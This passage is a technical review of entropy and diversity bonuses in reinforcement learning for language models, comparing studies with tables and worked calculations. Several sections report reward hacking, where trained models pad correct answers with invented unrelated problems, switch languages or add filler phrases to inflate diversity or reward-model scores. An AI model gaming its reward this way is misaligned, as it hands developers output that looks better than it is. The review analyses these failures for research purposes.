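Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that KL and entropy terms provably prevent collapse. They train a generator to insert errors into correct reasoning steps, and a second model to detect them. Their proof relies on the exponential in the formula for the target. An exponential is never zero, so any output with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability under the target. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

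The target has full support, meaning that every output has a positive probability, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. In the first row of the table above, A still has 99.98% of the probability. With a KL penalty alone, each output keeps at least e^(−R/β) times its reference probability, where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 1, this factor is 37% at β = 1, which is real protection, but only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at β = 0.01.

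Full support also doesn't distinguish regularised models from unregularised ones, because standard language models have it whatever their training objective, even after a thorough collapse. For example, the models that ended up answering only 1 when asked to choose 1 or 2 at random still had full support.

Juneja and colleagues give the KL penalty and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01 each, so their effective temperature is 0.02. Their generator receives a reward of 1 for an error that the detector misses and 0 for one that it catches. If two errors are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy makes one that always escapes detection about 150 times as likely as one that escapes 90% of the time, and about 70 billion times as likely as one that escapes half the time. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the temperature approaches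 zero, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about collapse.

### The standard bonus in practice

The usual bonus adds up the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position in the sampled answers. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, tested it with a coefficient of 0.002 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 45.2% with the bonus and 45.0% without it. On a second small model, the averages were 62.5% and 61.6%. With the bonus, the first model reached plain GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57.

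A larger entropy coefficient can ruin a training run. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.001, the bonus barely affected entropy, which still fell early in training. At 0.005, five times larger, entropy exploded by step 40. The probabilities for the first token of an answer had become nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the solutions had become strings of meaningless tokens.

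In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with PPO on three tasks. An entropy bonus of 0.001 slightly lowered the score in four of the six comparisons. The table compares average accuracy in mathematics across these studies. Its last column shows results with each study's own modified bonus.

| Study | Model | Standard coefficient | No bonus | Standard bonus | Modified bonus |
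|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.002 | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.001 | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.001 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |

In the simple model with one adjustable score per output, a small entropy bonus starts out far weaker than the reward, which may be why such small coefficients do so little. In the earlier example, two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer has the other 50%. The reward raises the log-odds of the first correct answer over the second at a rate of (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.5, or 0.05. An entropy bonus changes the score of an output with probability p at a rate of −αp(log p + H), which here lowers those log-odds at a rate of 0.064α. With α = 0.002, the reward's effect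 is about 400 times as strong as the bonus's. By the time the model is 99% correct, the reward's effect is only about seven times as strong, but the leading answer already makes up 83% of the correct outputs.

### Why longer answers make the bonus harder to set

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so a text of 1,000 random tokens has an entropy of 1,000 × ln 152,064, or about 11,900 nats. If the bonus covers the entropy of the whole text, it adds 11.9 to the reward at α = 0.001, while a correct answer adds at most 1. With no KL penalty, the exact optimal policy would produce almost pure nonsense. Runs at this coefficient stay coherent only because training stops far short of the optimum.

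Shen proves a bound in the same terms. Apart from an error due to incomplete training, the bonus lowers performance by at most α times the logarithm of the ratio of possible responses to optimal ones. The loss can therefore grow with response length, vocabulary size and the rarity of optimal responses. This is an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that a run will lose much. In Shen's simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only one was.

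Huang and colleagues tested the effect of answer length by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different length caps and with entropy bonus coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01. Small bonuses helped at a cap of 512 tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, and at 32 tokens on Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. On MATH with caps of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient lowered accuracy. On Countdown with a cap of 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64.1% to zero.

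Their explanation is that the bonus moves a little probability to invalid tokens at every step. If that share is ε, an answer of T tokens contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.1%, this is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. The calculation assumes that one invalid token spoils the answer, which is too pessimistic for a model that can correct its errors.

In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on vocabulary size. They found that, on average, fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens have a probability above one in a million at a given step. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a token's probability p contains the factor 1 + log p, which is largest in magnitude for the rarest tokens. Hu and colleagues sum this factor over the rare tokens at every step, and the total grows with vocabulary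 size times the number of steps. In their test, an entropy coefficient of 0.05 drove the model towards a uniform distribution.

That total overstates the pressure on rare tokens. Training changes a token's score, and the derivative with respect to the score has an extra factor of p. If 150,000 tokens have a probability of 10⁻⁸ each, their derivatives add up to about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for a single alternative with a probability of 10%. The bonus should therefore act mostly on plausible alternatives until the rare tokens' combined probability has grown, which would fit the sudden explosions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sum is only a diagnostic and that the real update depends on the model's parameters, which could move many rare tokens together.

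### Clamped, selective and adaptive bonuses

If rare tokens cause the damage, leaving them out of the entropy should help. *TRE* does this by computing entropy only over the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability. On Countdown, this raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.0% for the smaller model and from 72.4% to 75.3% for the larger one, while the standard bonus changed it by less than a point. When the bonus instead covered a fixed number of top tokens, the smaller model's Countdown accuracy was 66.3% with two tokens and 65.0% with ten. This supports the explanation that rare tokens cause the damage, though the difference is small.

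Shen's clamped bonus excludes the least likely third of the vocabulary and adjusts its coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range. It had the best average score on both models. The smaller penalty in Shen's bound is very unlikely to explain this, because about 100,000 tokens remain and the largest possible entropy per token falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. In a direct comparison, the adaptive coefficient did not improve accuracy over a constant one, but it prevented runaway entropy and kept answers shorter. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since Shen reports each method's best checkpoint by test score. On AIME24, the standard bonus lowered the score by 2.5 points, or three attempts out of 120.

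Jiang and colleagues restrict the entropy bonus to the most plausible tokens and to the positions where the model is least certain, which are often words such as "Then" that begin a new step. They also replace the reward for entropy with a penalty for moving away from its starting level. With majority voting, average accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 49.2% for the standard bonus and 48.7% for no bonus. The penalty appears to matter most. Used alone, it gave 52.3%. When they kept both restrictions but restored the ordinary reward for entropy, entropy rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and accuracy fell to 44.3%.

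They also report that answers from their method are less predictable under the original model than answers from the other trained models, and take this as a sign of diversity. This is weak evidence because a model that always wrote the same unusual answer would get the same result. Their pass@k results are more relevant. Their method was best on AIME25 at 256 attempts, but slightly behind some alternatives on AIME24.

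In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply an entropy bonus only when entropy falls below its starting level. Entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped sharply at first, then recovered and stayed near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and surpassed the run without a bonus, so higher accuracy does not require lower entropy. In other runs, constant bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 made the model less overconfident in its wrong answers.

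They also found that responses were more diverse when entropy was higher, a relationship most of these studies did not check. But entropy did not reliably predict success. Its rank correlation with pass@64 ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics benchmark to −0.32 on an instruction-following test. Its correlation with average accuracy on programming problems was −0.89, in models that had trained only on mathematics.

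A token-level bonus may also produce the wrong kind of variety, since Yang and colleagues point out that a model can write many variations of a solution that all follow the same strategy. Hu and colleagues try to avoid this by adding a random seed number to half the training prompts. Their objective rewards entropy on ordinary prompts and penalises it on seeded ones, so the model can be confident for each seed while its approach differs between seeds. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

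### The best case for entropy control

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, make the fullest case for controlling entropy throughout training. They show that entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are already likely. Their method REPO counters this by adjusting the advantages so that unlikely tokens gain more in good answers and lose less in bad ones. A controller doubles the strength of the adjustment when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level. They prove that one version of REPO is equivalent to an entropy bonus estimated from samples, so the formula for the optimum applies to that version too. A second method, ADAPO, varies the upper clipping limit instead of the advantages. This limit controls how far an update can raise a token's probability.

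In experiments with Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-32B on competition mathematics and AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, training with GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modify. Checkpoints from runs with more entropy over the whole course of training also tended to be more accurate, particularly on AppWorld. This is a correlation across algorithms that also differ in other ways.

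Their two-stage training experiment is better evidence that losing variety does harm. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one task, then trained the best checkpoint on the other, using three random seeds. Models trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage, while those trained with REPO still had enough entropy to explore and learned much more. The result held whichever task came first. A developer who looked only at the first task's score could miss this harm.

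However, the highest AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from RLOO, which has no explicit entropy control. RLOO is a simple policy-gradient method that uses each batch of answers for only one update. Petrenko and colleagues ran it in a more precise number format than the common 16-bit one, BF16. They had found that rounding in BF16 makes clipping hold back unlikely tokens too early. After they corrected this and changed the format, entropy rose in one DAPO run where it had previously collapsed. Some of the collapses that researchers have tried to fix with bonuses may therefore be numerical artefacts.

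### Accuracy under a verifier and true reward

These experiments provide little evidence about reward misspecification. Shen, Jiang and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Petrenko and colleagues all trained their models with rule-based checks, such as answer matching or unit tests, and evaluated them mainly with similar checks. The gains in accuracy are real, but they show only how entropy control affects learning when the reward is nearly right.

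Only Huang and colleagues also trained with a learned reward, on a task of giving helpful and harmless answers. They treated the reward model's score as the truth, used the same reward model for testing, and explicitly left reward hacking out of scope. Their modified bonus raised the smaller model's average score from 3.24 to 3.88, close to the top of the reward model's range of −3.5 to 4.0. The answers may have been excellent, or the model may have learned to exploit the reward model. A separate judge would be needed to tell which.

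The higher score may reflect exploitation of the reward model. These runs had no KL penalty, so the exact optimum without a bonus already has the highest possible proxy reward, and adding a bonus can only lower it. The higher score must therefore come from a better search during training. A wider search is also more likely to find rare answers that the reward model overrates.

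## Whether diversity bonuses prevent over-concentration

A diversity bonus rewards a model for outputs that differ in a way the developer has chosen, such as the strategy of a proof or the plot of a story, whereas an entropy bonus rewards unpredictability even if only the wording varies. The diversity bonus for an output can fall as the model produces that output more often, so unlike a fixed score, it can favour choosing evenly among equally good answers.

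### One update, step by step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a method called DARLING, which handles each prompt as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers, eight in their experiments.
2. A reward model or a verifier scores the quality of each answer.
3. A classifier sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning or, in mathematics, the same strategy.
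4. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that belong to different clusters.
5. Training multiplies quality by diversity and subtracts the group's mean to get the advantage.

Suppose that, of eight answers to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, five use the quadratic formula and are correct, one uses factoring and is correct, and two use trial and error and are wrong.

| Answers | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
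|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by formula | 1 | 3/7 | 0.43 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| 1 by factoring | 1 | 7/7 | 1.00 | +0.61 | +0.25 |
| 2 by trial and error, wrong | 0 | 6/7 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.75 |

The factoring answer now gets 17 times the advantage of each formula answer. The wrong answers gain nothing from being unusual, because their quality is zero.

If all eight answers are correct, seven using the formula and one using factoring, ordinary GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. DARLING gives the formula answers −0.11 and the factoring answer +0.75, so it can restore variety even on problems the model already answers correctly.

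*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the weighting later, after GRPO has computed the advantages. A larger model from the same family clusters the answers by strategy, and training divides each answer's advantage by the size of its cluster raised to a power between 0 and 1. This can slow narrowing while the model still makes mistakes, but it gives no signal on a problem that the model always solves, because every advantage there is zero.

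The division also applies to wrong answers. At a power of 1, the two trial-and-error answers above would each receive half the usual penalty, while a single wrong answer that used an unusual strategy would receive the full penalty. Rare strategies that often fail at first are therefore penalised more heavily than common mistakes.

### The distribution the bonus favours

A simple calculation shows where DARLING's reward leads without a KL penalty. Suppose strategy i has quality r_i and the model uses it with probability p_i. Each other answer in the group differs from it with probability 1 − p_i, so its expected reward is

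$$r_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

A strategy with a higher reward than the others becomes more common, which lowers its reward. The probabilities settle when all the strategies still in use receive the same reward. If these strategies are equally good, they end up equally likely, whatever their probabilities under the reference model. This is the equal-probability standard that GX-Chen and colleagues favour, applied to clusters.

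The next table applies the calculation to the earlier example, in which outputs A, B and C have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0. It also covers a bonus that adds a multiple of diversity to the reward. The figures omit a small correction for group size.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone, KL penalty at β = 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| Quality × diversity | 53% | 47% | 0 |
| Quality + diversity | 55% | 45% | 0 |
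| Quality + 10 × diversity | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Quality + 100 × diversity | 33.7% | 33.6% | 32.7% |

Multiplying the reward by a diversity bonus keeps both good answers and drops the failed one. Adding the bonus to the reward does the same when the bonus has a low weight, but at a high weight the model scores higher by sometimes giving a failed answer, because that answer differs from the others.

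*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty et al., 2025) measures diversity for the whole group of answers at once. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes a matrix L of similarities between the embeddings. The bonus is α log det(L + I), where α is a weight, det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix. The determinant of L is the squared volume that the embeddings span, so it is zero if any two answers have the same embedding.

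They tested this measure by asking a model to recommend a city 100 times:

| Training | Most frequent answers | Different cities | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Bonus for average distance between pairs | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Determinant bonus | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 11 | 4.6 |

Two distant clusters are enough to score well on the average-distance bonus, so the model mostly recommended two cities. The determinant bonus works better because repeated answers add no volume, but nearly half the recommendations were still for Budapest.

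### Results on variety and accuracy

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with β = 0.001 and a learned reward model. They counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that each have many good answers, and used GPT-4o to judge quality on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
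| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Diversity bonus with that division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING (diversity bonus without it) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The headline comparison, 55.2% against 48.7%, reflects both removing the division and adding the diversity bonus. Removing the division accounts for more than half of the gain in quality, and on creative-writing prompts the fair comparison is 68.8% against 68.1%. The effect on variety is much larger and clearly depends on the bonus. The measured effect on variety may be somewhat overstated, because the training classifier and the NoveltyBench classifier were trained on the same human annotations. The training classifier matched human judgements on only 78% of held-out pairs.

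The mathematics results do not depend on that classifier. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average pass@1 across four competition benchmarks from 23.4% to 26.9%, and its pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 points in pass@128.

*Rewarding the Rare* reports the average height of the pass@k curve for k up to 256. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, this was 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.335 with the uniqueness weighting. Ordinary training therefore made repeated attempts less successful on average, while the weighting made them more successful than before training. The weighting's advantage over other methods for preserving exploration was small. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with k up to 128, it scored 0.264, compared with 0.261 for a method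 that concentrates updates on uncertain tokens and 0.258 for DAPO.

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called DIVER, which measures diversity with less computation, using the overlap of word sequences and the share of formulas that appear in no other answer. DIVER's pass@32 on AIME25 was 6.7 points higher than the baselines', a difference of two problems out of 30. A separate experiment gave more direct evidence that variety during training helps. They trained one model on the more varied GRPO answers and another on the less varied ones, and the first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

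They also claim to prove that their bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but their formula contradicts this. Summed over a complete answer, the bonus is a reward for that answer's diversity, so two correct answers that tied before can receive different rewards. If the optimal policies did stay the same, the bonus could not make any mixture of correct answers better than repeating a single one.

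### Novelty and entropy bonuses compared

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. They fine-tuned it on worked puzzle solutions, then used reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus for correct solutions only. To calculate the bonus, they averaged the surprisal of the 100 tokens in each solution that were least likely under a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. They standardised this average across the correct solutions to the same puzzle, limited the result to between −2 and 2, and added a tenth of it to the reward.

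Maniparambil and colleagues compared the novelty bonus with an entropy bonus in a small pilot with two kinds of puzzle and shorter answers. Both runs reached a best pass@32 of 28.0%, but the entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. They present the pilot as a way of choosing a method for the full experiment, and did not run the entropy bonus at full scale. An adaptive entropy coefficient, which prevented runaway entropy in Shen's experiments, might have narrowed the gap in stability.

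At full scale, pass@32 on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard was 36% with the novelty bonus and 29% without it. The novelty run solved 16 problems that the plain run missed, and missed nine that the plain run solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time. The bonus also hurt performance on the training task, where accuracy on one puzzle type, Bridges, was 46.0% with it and 79.5% without it.

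Unlike DARLING's diversity score, this bonus does not fall as a solution becomes common. Of two correct solutions, the one with higher surprisal under the frozen model always gets the larger reward. When the two are equally frequent, the rewards differ by 0.2. At the β of 0.001 used in these runs, that difference would multiply the odds of the higher-reward solution over the other by e^200 at the optimum. With enough training, the bonus could therefore concentrate the model on one unusual solution. The best mathematics result came after only 15 steps, so the benefit must come from the path training takes rather than from the optimum.

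Chen and colleagues also compared their determinant bonus with an entropy bonus, and which did better depended on the task. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the average reward was 5.92 with the determinant bonus, 4.71 with the entropy bonus and 5.65 with neither. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the entropy bonus did slightly better, with a pass@10 of 92.6% compared with 91.2% for the determinant bonus.

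### How models exploit the measure

A diversity score is also a proxy, and a model can raise it without offering the variety the developer wanted. Chen and colleagues saw this on GSM8K when the only quality reward was for a correct final answer. The model secured the reward by solving the problem, then added unrelated material that made its answers look different. In one answer, it worked out how many coins someone had and then went on to a multiple-choice question about sums of powers of 5.

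One attempted fix multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, to reduce the reward for irrelevant text. The model then added text that was only superficially related to the prompt. In one answer, it correctly calculated Bobby's weekly lunch and break time, then invented a second problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The exploit disappeared when a reward model that scored the entire response replaced the correctness check. This result weakens the usual argument for dropping the KL penalty when a verifier supplies the reward. The verifier may judge the final answer accurately, but it does not score the surrounding text, and the diversity bonus rewards the model for filling that text with anything that raises the score.

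Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On mathematics, the model switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO.

Even the classifier-based diversity bonus can still reward variation that isn't useful. One NoveltyBench prompt asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, the model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification despite the instruction. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. They report the same pattern when the model repeats a random number, although rewording the text around it adds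 no useful variety.

### Multiplication, caps and quality thresholds

Multiplying the diversity score by quality stops a wrong answer from earning a bonus when its quality is zero. It did not stop the language switching, which occurred even though Li and colleagues were already multiplying the word-sequence score by correctness. Giving a bonus only to correct answers, as DIVER and the novelty bonus do, likewise would not stop correct answers from earning it by switching languages.

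Li and colleagues got similar results from multiplying the two scores and from standardising and adding them. Multiplication gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate (55.2% versus 53.2%) and more distinct answers (5.49 versus 5.23), while addition was ahead by 0.4 points on creative writing. They chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't require tuning a weight.

Multiplying a learned reward by a diversity score makes the result depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every score from a Bradley-Terry reward model leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, but it can change which answer has the higher product. Suppose a common answer scores 2 with a diversity of 0.5, and a rare one scores 0.9 with a diversity of 1. The common answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9. After adding 10 to both scores, the rare one wins by 10.9 to 6.0. Negative scores reverse the effect of the bonus, because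 an unusual answer is then penalised more than an equally bad common one.

The best evidence for a cap comes from Chen and colleagues. Without the identity matrix term γI, log det(L) falls without limit as two answers become alike. Adding the term, with γ > 0, limits the fall, and a smaller γ gives a looser limit. The table shows the results on Dolly. Its third column gives the difference in bonus, calculated from the formula, between four answers with perpendicular embeddings and four identical ones.

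| α | γ | Extra bonus for four unrelated answers | Share of distinct four-word sequences | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.94 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.88 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

Chen and colleagues scaled the rewards so that the best answers score about 1 each and four excellent answers total about 4. In the last row, the bonus for being unrelated exceeds that total, and quality collapses. A cap on the bonus therefore has to be small relative to the quality reward. Such a cap limits how much quality a model will give up for diversity, but it would not stop padding that doesn't lower the quality reward.

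A quality threshold withholds the bonus from poor answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that sets a threshold for each prompt. A reward model scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the mean. If the scores are spread symmetrically, the threshold is below the original model's average, so the test is fairly lenient. An answer that passes earns a bonus based on its distance from the nearest other answer.

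MoDA also assigns the model one of six numbered roles, with prompts such as "You are role 3", so the model can learn to give different answers in different roles. Without roles, a model trained with a bonus for whole groups draws its six answers independently and will sometimes repeat itself because it cannot coordinate them. A developer who wants a single answer leaves out the role.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, a version trained only for diversity had the most varied outputs, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. A version trained on the sum of quality and diversity, without a threshold, gained little variety at a diversity weight of 1. At weights of 10 and 100, its outputs were much more varied but it was less accurate when it used the roles, as the three-output calculation would suggest. The version trained with a threshold had the highest accuracy. These results support a threshold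 over an additive reward, though the paper also uses penalties for length, language switching and formatting, and notes that quality can drop without the language penalty.

### When the quality score is wrong

Thresholds, multiplication and most caps compare diversity with a quality score, so they are only as reliable as that score. In the earlier example of a flawed reward, the proxy scores confident-sounding answers 0.72 and careful ones, which are better, only 0.56. If each kind forms one cluster, multiplying by diversity gives careful answers 44% of the probability. The average true reward is then 0.69, higher than any value of β achieved.

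The result changes if there are several different ways to sound confident.

| Clusters of confident answers | Probability of a careful answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.62 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.60 |

With ten clusters, the model spreads its probability evenly over ten inferior answers and never gives the careful one, yet it would score very well on diversity. A threshold at a proxy score of 0.6 could make this worse, because only the confident answers would qualify for the bonus. In the earlier two-by-two comparison, this model is no longer over-concentrated, but its true reward has still fallen.

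*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a threshold based on a reward model that favours long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned to begin its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the phrases raised the score only to 3.30, so they explain less than half of the loss.

The paper's other results show why it matters which outputs a study grades. It measures general ability with seven benchmarks that have known answers, using the model without roles. Average accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with its reasoning mode off, but only from 75.8% to 76.8% with it on. More than four-fifths of the larger gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which the starting model had done unusually badly. The varied answers themselves often got worse by each benchmark's own quality score:

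| Model | Diversity, before and after | NoveltyBench quality | Hypothesis quality | Research-idea quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.16 → 0.42 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.17 → 0.70 | 4.90 → 3.39 | 3.93 → 3.71 | 3.79 → 3.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 4.80 → 6.17 | 3.60 → 3.65 | 2.62 → 2.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.33 → 0.50 | 4.14 → 2.70 | 3.75 → 3.68 | 2.57 → 2.58 |

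Quality fell in eight of the twelve comparisons, usually by a small amount. The comparison with the largest increase in diversity also had the largest fall in quality.

When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges instead of the reward model from training, DARLING did better than plain GRPO on general and creative prompts. On a set of hard prompts, it scored 31.1% to GRPO's 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. *Forty Shades of Blue* retested DARLING on Qwen3-8B, with less favourable results. With the original training prompts, average accuracy barely changed, at 62.7%, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%. With a different set of prompts, average accuracy fell to 57.9%. The retest comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that DARLING's gains depend on the model and the training data.

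Chen and colleagues scored their summaries, stories and general answers with a reward model like the one used in training, so those results do not rule out exploitation. Their GSM8K accuracy is a better check because they trained with a learned reward but tested answers against known solutions. Pass@1 was 76.3% with the bonus and 76.8% without it, while pass@10 rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. They also asked people to rate the outputs for 18 prompts, but only for diversity. The ratings favoured the bonus on 17 prompts and tied on the other. Chen and colleagues describe these ratings as highly correlated with those of their automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, but the published scores correlate at only about 0.4.

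## Changing the target or repairing the reward

A bonus adds a competing term to the original objective. Developers can instead change the target distribution, the measure of distance from it, or the reward itself. These changes address different causes of over-concentration, so removing one cause can leave another in place or make it worse.

### Equal probability above a threshold

Two outputs with different rewards and different reference probabilities can tie in the target distribution at one particular β. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this around by keeping β fixed and changing the rewards so that every good output ties. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold τ. Among the outputs that score at least τ, the one with the highest reference probability serves as the anchor, z. Outputs below the threshold keep their rewards, and each output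 y at or above it gets

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

Its weight in the target distribution is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so all the outputs that reach the threshold have the same probability.

A small change to the reward can be enough to balance the target. In the earlier example, two correct answers had reference probabilities of 10% and 0.01%, and the target at a low β gave them 99.9% and 0.1%. Adding 0.0069 to the rarer answer's reward at β = 0.001, or 0.28 at β = 0.04, makes the split 50/50. MARA also removes reward differences above the threshold. In the three-output example at β = 0.01, a threshold of 0.8 makes B the anchor and lowers A's reward from 1.0 to 0.915. A's probability then falls from 99.98% to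 50%, B gets the other 50%, and the average original reward falls from 1.00 to 0.95.

MARA therefore addresses the shape of the optimum. For good outputs, the correction cancels the pull towards the reference model and leaves only the entropy part of the KL penalty, so it acts like an entropy bonus that applies only to good outputs. But with a verifier that checks only the final answer, rambling texts would dominate the exact target, as they do whenever all correct texts are equally likely. In practice, MARA picks its anchor from the current batch and can correct only the rewards of texts the model generates.

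Nearly all the ordinary runs collapsed on the task of choosing 1 or 2 at random, but many MARA runs learned the required format and gave the two answers about equally often. Across checkpoints, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and exceeded it on variety, with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty. Some MARA runs did not end up balanced, perhaps because the correction is weak when β is small. If the starting model gave 1 nine times as often as 2, the correction at β = 0.001 would be 0.0022, compared with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer.

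The results on creative questions are more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model, set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards, and scored the test answers with both that reward model and a second one.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | Diversity of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
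| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Semantic diversity, which compares the meanings of answers through their embeddings, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not improve on the baselines. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a gain that is unlikely to be noise. The clearest improvement is in the diversity of word sequences, which fits the method because it equalises texts without accounting for which ones express the same idea.

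### Dividing the reward by frequency

A model can also narrow during training when the optimum is not narrow, because each update reinforces common answers more often than rare ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* removes this advantage by dividing an outcome's reward by its current probability, a method it calls inverse probability scaling. In the simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, the score then changes at the rate

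$$r_i - p_i \sum_k r_k$$

The rate is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the earlier case, two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer has 50%. Ordinary training raises the scores of the correct answers at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. After scaling, the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, so the rarer answer catches up.

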